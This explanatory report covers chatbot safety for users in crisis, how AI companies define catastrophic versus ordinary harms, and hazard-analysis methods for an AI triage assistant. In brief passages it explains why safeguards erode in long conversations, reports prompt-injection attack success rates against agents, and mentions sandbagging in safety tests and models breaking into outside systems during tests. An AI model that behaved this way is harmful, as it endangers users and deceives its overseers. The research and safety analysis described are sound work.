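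Comparing these shares with a national survey can't show whether ChatGPT's users are more or less suicidal than other people, because the survey covers a year and OpenAI's figures cover a week. In the United States, about 1.8 percent of adults said they had made a suicide plan during 2024, twelve times OpenAI's 0.15 percent. But the share of ChatGPT's users over a year could be anywhere from 0.15 percent, if the same people showed signs every week, to 7.8 percent, if different people did each week. The survey result lies within that range.

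The figure for psychosis has a similar problem. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, which is more than four times the 0.07 percent that OpenAI reported. But most people with schizophrenia are not in an emergency in any given week, and many wouldn't discuss it with a chatbot.

So the figures are no evidence that ChatGPT causes crises, but they do show how often its replies could matter. If one in 1,000 of the 1.2 million people in the first row received a reply that made suicide more likely, that would be 1,200 people a week.

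### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short conversations and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade in long ones. The company explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text the crisis line at 988.

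A chatbot generates each reply from the text of the conversation so far. At the start, the company's instructions make up much of that text, but after several hundred messages they are a tiny part of it. The chatbot's earlier replies also act as examples, so after weeks of playing a loyal friend who keeps secrets, it is more likely to reply that way again. Developers have tended to train and test models on short exchanges, so a very long conversation may be unlike anything in the training data. A filter that checks one message at a time can also miss a danger that is obvious from the last fifty messages.

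Heavy users would face more risk even if the quality of a chatbot's replies never declined. Suppose one reply in 1,000 to a person in crisis is dangerous, and errors are independent. The chance of getting at least one dangerous reply is 1 percent for someone who receives ten replies and 63 percent for someone who receives 1,000.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published results for both kinds of test in December 2025. When a single message showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2 percent of the time. In longer test conversations, it did so 56 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98.6 percent and 86 percent. The longer conversations were also more ambiguous, so length doesn't fully explain the lower scores. But a company that tested only single messages would have thought the two models almost equally safe.

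OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 stayed more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the update met the company's standards 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI had chosen cases that models found hard, so the remaining 9 percent does not measure how often suicidal users got a bad answer. The standard is also inexact, since clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge the same replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

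Long conversations are a problem in AI toys too. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested several in 2025 and found that their safeguards could break down in longer sessions. A teddy bear called Kumma discussed sexual topics and told testers where to find dangerous household objects. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Amazon was removing most chatbot toys for children from its American marketplace after investigations found disturbing responses. These tests are evidence of a hazard rather than of injuries. But toy makers know that their users are children, so they have less excuse for missing the problem than makers of general chatbots might have.

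### How chatbots answer in tests

In a 2025 study in *Psychiatric Services*, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND tested how ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini answered 30 questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians first rated how likely a direct answer to each question was to help someone harm themselves. The researchers then asked each chatbot each question 100 times, for 9,000 answers.

None of the chatbots directly answered the questions with the highest risk. At the next-highest level, ChatGPT gave direct answers 78 percent of the time, Claude 69 percent and Gemini 20 percent. But Gemini also avoided many harmless questions, and someone who gets no answer about where to find help is not safer. The chatbots handled the extremes sensibly but didn't reliably distinguish the levels in between. The test used single questions, so it couldn't detect whether the chatbots became less cautious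 during longer conversations.

In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues tested how eight models respond to delusional users. They ran each model through 16 simulated conversations of 12 messages, in which the user's delusion became steadily more dangerous. On average, the models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the places where one was appropriate, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never offered one. They did worse when the user only hinted at a harmful plan. Because the conversations were scripted, these figures show a weakness in the models but don't measure the risk to a typical user.

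Tests of chatbots' medical advice have also found dangerous gaps. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had launched that January. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex, which produced 960 answers. ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but in 52 percent of the emergency cases it recommended care that was not urgent enough. Its crisis message for suicidal users also appeared unpredictably, and less often when the user described a specific method, even though having a method in mind usually means greater danger.

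### What happens to the people who use them

A chatbot's good answer helps only if the user understands it and acts on it. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Each participant read about a medical problem and had to name a likely condition and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

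The models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time when the researchers gave them the cases directly. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, and they chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 percent of cases. Neither result was better than the control group's. Participants often left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The trial used 2024 models and imaginary illnesses. Newer models may ask better questions, but only a test with real people can show whether that improves users' results enough to match what the models achieve alone.

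In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025), Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute had 2,302 people in Britain talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75 percent of those who had asked for advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. The advice was rarely unsafe. The trial makes it plausible that bad advice can change behaviour, although people may exaggerate how much advice they follow.

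Purpose-built chatbots have done better. In a trial that Michael Heinz and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders used a chatbot called Therabot, and 104 waited for access. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group and by 2.6 points in the waiting group. That is a worthwhile improvement, but comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends to make it look more effective than it is, because people who are waiting get no attention. Staff also read the conversations and intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot. ChatGPT's users have no such team, and the trial did not enrol people who were actively suicidal.

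Some people credit ordinary companion chatbots with saving their lives. In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used one called Replika. Thirty of them said without prompting that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Their accounts have the same weakness as those in the lawsuits, because nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot, so it would be inconsistent to accept one kind and dismiss the other.

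Evidence on heavy use is harder to interpret. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

### Evidence that would establish a rate

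To find out how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent, researchers would need to compare similar people with different exposure to chatbots. Nobody could ethically give suicidal users a chatbot expected to harm them. But a company that has developed a better safeguard could release it to a random half of its users first, then compare deaths and suicide attempts in the two groups.

The groups would have to be enormous. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in the death rate by a factor of r, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a trial must record about 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln r)² deaths. For a safeguard that cuts suicides by a tenth, r is 0.9 and the trial must record about 2,800 deaths. At nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, it would have to follow about 33 million people for a year. Suicide attempts are far more common, at about 0.8 percent of American adults a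 year, so a trial could detect the same reduction in attempts by following about 370,000 people for a year.

Only the largest chatbot companies have that many users, and they don't normally learn when a user dies or goes to a hospital. An independent body could match account records to death and hospital records without giving the company anyone's medical history. It would also need to include people who stopped using the product, because activity logs don't show whether a user died or lost interest.

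Changes that companies make anyway could provide weaker evidence. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, for example, researchers with access to usage and health records could have checked whether suicide attempts fell among its heaviest users compared with similar people who had already switched models. Losing a companion can itself cause distress, so they would have needed to track the effect over months.

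Researchers could also learn from comparing the chat histories of people who have died with those of living people who had similar psychiatric histories and were in similar distress. Matching on distress is essential, because otherwise chatbots would look dangerous simply because people in crisis use them at night, when they have few others to talk to.

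## What do AI companies count as a safety risk, and where do ordinary harms fit?

OpenAI tests how its models handle conversations about suicide and whether they could help someone make a biological weapon, and it describes both as safety work. But its most detailed published rules for holding back a release concern weapons and other extreme dangers, not bad advice to a single user. Companies that operate driverless cars or make medical devices focus on injuries to one person or a few people at a time. Businesses that buy AI often consider the risks to themselves first.

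### Who can stop a release

| Company | Harms it mainly assesses | Who assesses them | What can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless-car operator | Crashes that injure passengers or other road users | Its own engineers, with regulators checking permits and crash reports | The company's own review, a state permit decision or a recall |
| Medical device maker | Injury to patients from a wrong or late result | Its own staff, then a regulator | A regulator's refusal or a recall |
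| Developer of general models | Mass-casualty events and, separately, harmful replies to users | Its own staff, with some outside testers | Mostly the company's own leaders |
| Business that buys AI | Lawsuits, data leaks, lost money and injuries | Its buyers, lawyers and security staff | A manager who declines to buy the system or switch it on |

A driverless-car operator knows what its product is for and which roads it will use, so Waymo's engineers can list the hazards and set a limit for each. Waymo itself decides whether new software is ready, but it needs state permits to carry passengers in California. The state can also restrict the service, as it did when it closed its freeways to Waymo.

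A medical device maker usually follows ISO 14971, an international standard for identifying hazards, reducing risks and weighing the remaining risks against the benefits. Most AI medical devices also need FDA authorization before they can be sold in the United States. The evidence behind that authorization can be thin, but the process allows a regulator outside the company to block a product before it reaches patients.

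Whether the FDA reviews a product depends largely on its intended use, because American law defines medical devices that way. A company that sells an app for diagnosing rashes may need clearance. A general chatbot can usually comment on the same photograph without clearance, as long as its developer doesn't present it as a diagnostic tool. A wrong answer from either is equally dangerous to the person with the rash.

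A business that buys AI knows its customers and staff but knows little about how the model works. It may also mean something different by "risk". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the definitions in two standards. ISO 31000, which is for organisations of any kind, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities. Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm.

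A pharmacy chain that installs the medicines assistant might expect lawsuits over wrong doses to cost $3 million a year. If the chain insures itself against them for a fixed premium, its financial risk falls sharply, but the assistant's wrong doses harm as many customers as before. Ziosi and colleagues exclude such transfers of risk from their definition of risk mitigation because the transfers don't reduce harm.

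Nobody outside the chain normally has to approve the purchase. Starting in December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems to suspend any system they have reason to think is dangerous even when used according to the instructions.

### Thresholds for a catastrophe

Developers of the most capable general models publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which the company defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

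OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology, for example, if it can give meaningful help to someone with only basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then put safeguards in place before release. At "Critical", it also needs them during development.

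A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI can still release a model that reaches a threshold. It judged that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and released the model in September 2026 with stronger protections.

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). It was still applying the existing thresholds in *Path to Astra*, which it published on 1 September.

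California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, has a lower threshold. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its definition of catastrophic risk, which requires that a frontier model contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident of a listed kind. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the listed kinds as help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evasion of the developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, but they don't need the state's permission to release a model.

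OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet such legal requirements. It uses California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion from a single incident, and adds harmful manipulation, such as election interference, to the dangers it covers. Under this framework, OpenAI won't deploy a model if the remaining risk is above the level its own staff consider acceptable. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI therefore has two definitions of an extreme harm, one starting at 51 deaths and the other in the thousands.

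Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar focus, and Anthropic (2026) calls it a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July and provides for risk reports and outside reviewers.

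### Many deaths but no catastrophe

Deaths from ordinary use could far exceed these thresholds in total without ever counting towards them. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If each asks one question a week, that is about 12 billion questions a year. If one answer in 10 million led to a death, about 1,200 people would die each year, or more than three a day. But each death would be a separate incident with one victim, so none would come close to California's threshold.

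Suppose that another model has a 1% chance each year of helping someone release a chemical that kills 60 people. That averages 0.6 deaths a year, 1/2,000 of the toll from the bad health advice, but only this risk can count as catastrophic. The rates are invented, but the difference in treatment comes from the definition and would remain with other rates.

SB 53 would probably not cover the 1,200 deaths, even if they counted as a single incident because one faulty update caused them all. A mistaken dose is not a cyberattack, a serious crime, help with a weapon or an escape from human control.

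OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't say the deaths must come from a single incident, so scattered deaths could eventually add up to the thousands it requires. But the company tracks a danger under the Preparedness Framework only if it passes five tests. The harm must be plausible and severe enough, and the AI ability behind it must be measurable. The harm must also be "net new", which means people could not have caused it on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

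Bad dosing advice probably fails the last two tests. Websites gave people bad advice long before 2021, and a company that notices the first few deaths can correct its model before there are thousands. But the company has to notice those deaths, and chatbot developers don't normally learn when a user dies.

A high threshold is reasonable because a committee that had to review every complaint about a wrong dose would have less time for biological weapons. OpenAI says it set its threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work covers many lesser harms. California has also dealt with some ordinary harms in a separate law, SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A narrow definition of catastrophe does little damage if the rules for ordinary harms are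 as firm as the rules for catastrophes.

### Tests on ordinary conversations

Model developers deal with ordinary harms mainly through their products. They train models to respond carefully, add filters, and publish usage policies that prohibit certain uses. A usage policy is a weak safeguard against accidents, because a father who halves an adult dose for his child won't have read it.

Developers also publish system cards, reports on how they tested a model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers self-harm, mental health, emotional reliance on the chatbot, users under 18, and medical answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*, the company created its test sets for mental health and emotional reliance for an update in October 2025, almost three years after it launched ChatGPT.

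To address the weakness of safeguards in long conversations, OpenAI runs tests in which software plays a difficult user and adapts to the model's replies. OpenAI then measures the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It also scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, while Sol scored 60.5. Both models scored 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus, a different version of the test.

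OpenAI cautions that it built the conversation tests from cases its models had handled badly, so the results are a poor guide to error rates in normal use. The scores also don't measure injury. Graders mark a HealthBench answer against a list of criteria, and an answer could meet most of them while leaving out the one warning that would have prevented a poisoning.

The card says the model's behaviour should meet OpenAI's "safety bar", but its sections on self-harm and health don't give a score at which the company would have held back the release. They mostly compare Astra with earlier models, which doesn't show whether those models were safe enough. The FDA's 510(k) route has the same weakness. In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI had described in advance what would count as Critical and what it would then have to do.

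In October 2026, OpenAI announced tighter limits on the practical information about weapons that users under 18 can get, and said it would publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The report would be more useful for judging ordinary harms if it covered what happened to users as well as the models' responses.

### Ordinary, adversarial and catastrophic risk compared

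Companies have reasons beyond the number of victims to treat these risks differently.

| | Ordinary use | Adversarial | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do past frequencies help? | Yes, if someone counts the injuries and the product hasn't changed much | Somewhat, until attackers change their methods | Very little, because there are few or no past events |
| Does an opponent adapt? | No | Yes | Sometimes, such as a terrorist or the model itself |
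| How large can one event be? | Usually one person or a few | From one person to a great many | More than 50 casualties under SB 53, and possibly millions |
| Are failures independent? | Partly: accidents happen separately but can share a cause | No: attackers repeat and share what works | Often not: one cause can defeat several safeguards |
| Which safeguards work? | Better design, limits on use, monitoring and recalls | Access controls, filters, simulated attacks and quick repairs | Strong security, tight control of access, and a halt to development |

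Past frequencies are most useful for ordinary harms. Waymo's crash record gives a good idea of how many people its cars will injure on the same streets next year, provided the software doesn't get worse. A clean record is much less informative about catastrophes. By the rule of three, ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only rates above about 0.3 a year, or one every three or four years, so the true rate could still be unacceptably high. The models would also have changed so much that the early years would be poor evidence about the later ones.

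Test results have to be interpreted differently when an opponent can adapt. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as a web page. With 15 attempts per scenario, they succeeded an estimated 8.5 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt on Astra had the same independent chance of success, a single attempt would work about 0.6 percent of the time. An attacker will keep trying until a rare error appears, while an ordinary user who runs into one doesn't want to repeat it. In a loss-of-control scenario, the opponent could be the model, so OpenAI also studies "sandbagging", in which a model behaves differently in safety tests than in real use.

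Ordinary failures are less independent than they look. A bad update could make a medicines assistant more dangerous for all its users on the same day. The injuries would still be separate, though, and the company could withdraw the update after the first reports, whereas it can't withdraw instructions for a weapon once somebody has copied them.

These are classes of risk, not of product, and a single event can belong to more than one. In 2026, for example, models from several AI companies broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, although the companies had not intended this.

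### Does catastrophe get too much attention?

Some researchers think talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this argument in March 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in developing powerful AI. They wanted regulators to focus on the companies that build AI systems and the harms those systems cause now. On this view, hypothetical dangers are also convenient for companies, because making promises about future models is less expensive than fixing the products they already sell.

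Others reply that a company can't wait for accidents when the first one could kill thousands of people. OpenAI makes this argument in its Preparedness Framework, which calls past deployments an important source of information but says new kinds of severe risk may need safeguards against harms that have never happened. A company that set its priorities only by counting injuries would spend nothing on preventing an AI-assisted pandemic until one had begun.

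In three experiments published in *PNAS* in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the first argument with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential threats from AI made people more worried about those threats but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both, though it doesn't show how companies divide their money and staff.

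Within a company, work on catastrophic risks and work on ordinary harms compete for some resources. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds roughly 20 percent to the computing they need. But without the monitoring, OpenAI might have spent that money on faster chatbots rather than on suicide prevention, so the cost alone doesn't prove that work on catastrophes takes resources from work on ordinary harms. OpenAI's written rules are stronger evidence of neglect, because they describe in advance which weapons-related abilities would delay a release, while the company publishes no comparable limit for bad medical advice.

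Comparing expected deaths doesn't settle the dispute either. If an event that would kill a million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, close to the 1,200 in the dosing example. The toll falls to 100 if the chance is 1 in 10,000 and rises to 10,000 if it is 1 in 100. Nobody can measure the chance well enough to choose between these figures, so either side can assume a probability that supports its position.

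Established safety methods can help with unprecedented events. Nuclear engineers estimated the risk of meltdowns long before they had many to study, by working out which combinations of failures would cause one. Carmakers that follow ISO 21448 likewise search for hazards that nobody has seen. Ziosi and colleagues cite recent proposals to adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI. This is difficult because reactor engineers can use measured failure rates for pumps and valves, but no such rates exist for a terrorist's persistence or a model's hidden abilities. Companies can still use these methods to work out how a catastrophe might unfold and where to interrupt it, even if the resulting probability is little better than a guess.

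### Can one process serve both?

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. One way to test whether a single process could work is to take two hazards through these stages: an answer that recommends too high a dose, and help for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon.

Planning and identifying risks are much the same for both. The company states what the product does and who will use it, then asks how somebody could get hurt.

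The company can sample real dosing questions, count the dangerous answers and estimate how many people follow them. But to assess the weapon risk, it has to rely on tests of what the model can do and on experts' estimates. OpenAI treats the result of a one-off test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

The burden of proof should also differ between ordinary and catastrophic harms. A company can set a tolerable number of dosing injuries and check whether the product stays below it, but it can't use this method for pandemics. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If a company applied that rule to every possible dosing error, it could never release the assistant, and users would lose its benefits.

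A measure that helps with one kind of risk can do little about another. Releasing the medicines assistant to 1 percent of users first is sensible, because the company learns from a small number of mistakes. It offers little protection against the weapon if one of those users wants to build it.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that the safety cases now common for frontier models rely too heavily on tests at the time of release. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers reduced the dangers throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in testing. As an example, they apply a conventional risk assessment to an AI model, treating its weapons-related abilities and its possible deception of its developers as hazardous events. The example shows that established methods can describe catastrophic risks, but without a trial at a company,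 it doesn't show that those methods would control them.

The same process can therefore cover both kinds of risk if it has one list of hazards, a written limit for each hazard, and a person with the authority to stop a release. It must also accept different evidence for each kind, and it would fail if every hazard had to meet the same threshold. A committee that considers only incidents with more than 50 casualties would never review the dosing error, and one that acts only on recorded injuries would respond to the weapon too late.

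A practice in OpenAI's newer framework would suit both. The company records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning invalid. For the medicines assistant, the company might record that the risk is acceptable as long as nine in ten users check the packet. If a survey found that far fewer did, the company would have to reconsider the release.

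## How is a hazard analysis of an AI product done?

A company can't explain why a risk is acceptable until it has worked out how its product could hurt people, how often and how badly. Engineers call this a hazard analysis. They state the product's use and operating conditions, list the hazards, trace how each could lead to harm, and estimate how severe and how probable that harm is. Then they choose safeguards, judge the risk that remains and write the safety case.

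The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out a similar process in eight steps. It covers military equipment, but Khlaaf recommends building AI risk assessments on it because it deals with whole systems, including their software and users.

Suppose a health insurer runs a telephone line staffed by nurses and buys an AI assistant that takes down each caller's symptoms and ranks the call by urgency. Nurses ring people back in that order, but they can move a call up the list if they think it is ranked too low. The figures in this example are invented.

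### Listing the hazards

The insurer first writes down the operating conditions. The assistant will rank calls from adults who speak English, at times when at least six nurses are on duty. The number of nurses matters because a wrong rank does little damage if everybody gets a call back within five minutes.

Next, the analysts list hazards. MIL-STD-882E tells them to use accident records, experience with similar systems, and what they know about users' abilities. Khlaaf offers a worksheet for recording what triggers each hazard and which groups of people it affects. In one entry, a skin cancer classifier misses a cancer on a patient who isn't white because its training data didn't properly represent some groups. Using the same worksheet, the insurer's analysts might identify callers who are having a stroke as a group at risk. Their speech may be slurred, so the software could misunderstand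 them because of the symptom that makes the call urgent.

The most obvious hazard is that the assistant gives an emergency a low rank. To trace how this could cause harm, the analysts might imagine a man who is having a heart attack but describes it as indigestion. The assistant ranks his call low, a nurse glances at the list and doesn't change the rank, and nobody rings him for three hours. The insurer could interrupt this sequence at several points, for example by asking better questions or limiting how long anyone waits.

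### Estimating the harm

The line takes 200,000 calls a year, and 1 percent of them are emergencies. The assistant ranks 2 percent of the emergencies too low. If nobody corrects the error, the caller has a 5 percent chance of serious harm, including death. Nurses working without the assistant would rank 3 percent of emergencies too low.

| Per year (invented figures) | Assistant, nurses correct 70% of errors | Assistant, nurses correct 40% of errors | Nurses alone |
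|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Ranked too low | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Left uncorrected | 12 | 24 | 60 |
| Callers seriously harmed | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3 |

The assistant would harm about six callers in ten years if nurses corrected 70 percent of its errors and 12 if they corrected 40 percent, compared with 30 for nurses alone. Nurses recognise 97 percent of emergencies by themselves, but they might correct only 40 percent of the assistant's errors because those are likely to be the hard cases, and a caller's low rank may make a nurse less suspicious.

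The analysts should check how far the assumed correction rate would have to fall, or the assumed miss rate rise, before the assistant was no safer than nurses alone.

| Assumption | Value used | Break-even if nurses correct 70% | Break-even if nurses correct 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies the assistant ranks too low | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of serious harm after an uncorrected assistant error | 5% | 25% | 12.5% |
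| Emergencies as a share of calls | 1% | None | None |

The share of emergencies affects both sides equally, so it changes the number of people harmed but not the comparison. The correction rate alone can't reverse the result, because even if nurses corrected nothing, the assistant would harm two callers a year, which is fewer than three.

The miss rate matters most because it is the most uncertain estimate. Epic's first sepsis model missed two thirds of cases at a hospital that had not helped to develop it. *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage*, a 2026 review, found that AI often outperformed traditional ways of ranking patients, but that most studies used a single institution and few tested the software elsewhere. The insurer therefore needs to measure the miss rate on its own callers. If it checked 500 confirmed emergencies and found ten misses, the 95 percent confidence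 interval for the miss rate would be about 1 to 3.7 percent, below both break-even points. Collecting 500 emergencies would take about three months of calls, and someone would have to find out what had been wrong with each caller.

Analysts should also check whether an error is as likely to lead to harm with the assistant as without it. If the software sends low-ranked callers to the bottom of a long list, a caller it wrongly ranks low may wait longer than they would have after a nurse's mistake.

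This calculation covers only one hazard. Suppose the assistant also marks 5 percent of ordinary calls as emergencies. It would then raise 9,900 false alarms a year alongside 1,960 real emergencies. About five of every six calls marked as emergencies would be false alarms, and the people who need urgent help would wait behind them.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team searches for hazards by asking how each part or step could fail and what would follow. They often score each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores. On the nurse line, they might give 9, 3 and 8 to speech recognition that drops the word "chest", which multiply to 216.

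Multiplying the scores can hide serious dangers. A failure scored 10, 3 and 3 gets 90, while one scored 5, 5 and 5 gets 125, even though the first may kill someone and the second may not.

Khlaaf objects to using FMEA on learned software on more basic grounds, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The assistant can mistake a heart attack for indigestion without any part being broken, so a list of parts won't reveal the problem.

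FMEA can still help with the rest of the system, and Khlaaf accepts that it has a place within a wider analysis, for defects in components. Another entry in the worksheet describes an ordinary programming fault that sets a driverless car's speed limit to an invalid value and makes the car accelerate uncontrollably. FMEA is also a good way to find faults in the nurse line's telephone system, its database and the screen that shows the list of calls. If the screen freezes, nobody will see the assistant's ranking, even if it is perfect.

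A team can also apply FMEA to the steps people take. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, studied a tool that automatically plans radiotherapy for cancer patients. Experts had already carried out FMEAs of it, one of which listed 290 possible failures. The researchers asked four language models for more and received 190 suggestions. They kept 79 after removing duplicates, known failures, and ideas that were irrelevant or too vague.

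Only three of the 79 scored above 125, the researchers' threshold for high risk, and all three concerned responsibility for checking. The highest, at 360, was that staff skip their own checks because they assume the software or a colleague has done them. The other two were that people leave the checking to somebody else without saying so, and that nobody has the job of checking the outlines the software draws on a scan. Two groups of users in South Africa found these failures plausible but said their own procedures made them less likely.

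The study shows that FMEA can find problems in how people and software interact, but only if somebody thinks of them. The scores also depended heavily on who gave them. The language models gave the 79 failures an average score of 110, and the experts gave them an average of 36.

### The severity-probability matrix

MIL-STD-882E uses a matrix to rate each hazard by its severity and probability. Severity has four categories, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic", and any hazard that could cause a single death is Catastrophic. This is a much lower threshold than the word has in laws and company policies on catastrophic AI risk. Probability has five levels, from "Improbable" to "Frequent", and a sixth for hazards that designers have eliminated. A Catastrophic hazard with a "Remote" probability, for example, has a rating of Serious.

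The matrix helps sort a long list of hazards and decide who must approve each one, but it is poor at comparing options. On the nurse line, the chance of serious harm per call is three in a million if nurses correct 70 percent of errors, six in a million if they correct 40 percent, and 15 in a million without the assistant. All three options get the same rating, Serious, because they all count as "Remote" in the standard's example thresholds, which runs from one in a million up to one in 1,000. With 200,000 calls a year, that range would cover from 0.2 to almost 200 people seriously harmed each year.

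The rating also depends on the unit the analyst chooses for probability. The standard allows probability per item, per mile or per year of service, among others. If the analyst chooses years, the nurse line's 0.6 serious harms per year count as "Frequent", which raises the rating from Serious to High even though the danger is the same.

A committee chose the thresholds, according to 2005 slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association. The scale had too few levels for each to be a tenth of the one before, so the committee skipped from one in 1,000 to one in a million, a figure that came from munitions and seemed "unapproachable". The Department of Defense updated the standard in 2023, and in 2024 a working group listed 62 gaps in it, according to later NDIA slides.

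### Unsafe control actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the injuries a company wants to prevent. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it for complex systems. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies it to products that use machine learning.

Analysts first define the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. On the nurse line, for example, the assistant controls the order of the calls and nurses can change it. For every control action, the analysts ask whether it could be dangerous if it is missing, wrong or badly timed, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon. Finally, they look for what might cause each dangerous case.

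| How the action could be unsafe | The assistant ranks a call | A nurse moves a call up |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A caller speaks Spanish, gets no rank and never appears on the list | The nurse doubts a low rank but leaves it |
| Wrong | An emergency gets a low rank | The nurse puts a routine call ahead of an emergency |
| Badly timed | The rank appears after the caller has given up | The nurse first looks at the call after two hours |
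| Stops too soon | The rank stays the same while the caller gets worse | The list resets when the next shift starts |

Most of these can happen even with a very accurate model. The diagram would also show where feedback is missing. If nurses never find out what happened to callers who were ranked low, they can't learn when to distrust the assistant.

Recent studies suggest that STPA is good at finding such problems. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) analysed a highly automated system that adjusts a patient's radiotherapy plan at each session. The analysis found 496 unsafe control actions, most of which arose from interactions between staff and the system rather than from system failures. The most common causes were distraction or forgetting, rushing, and poor training.

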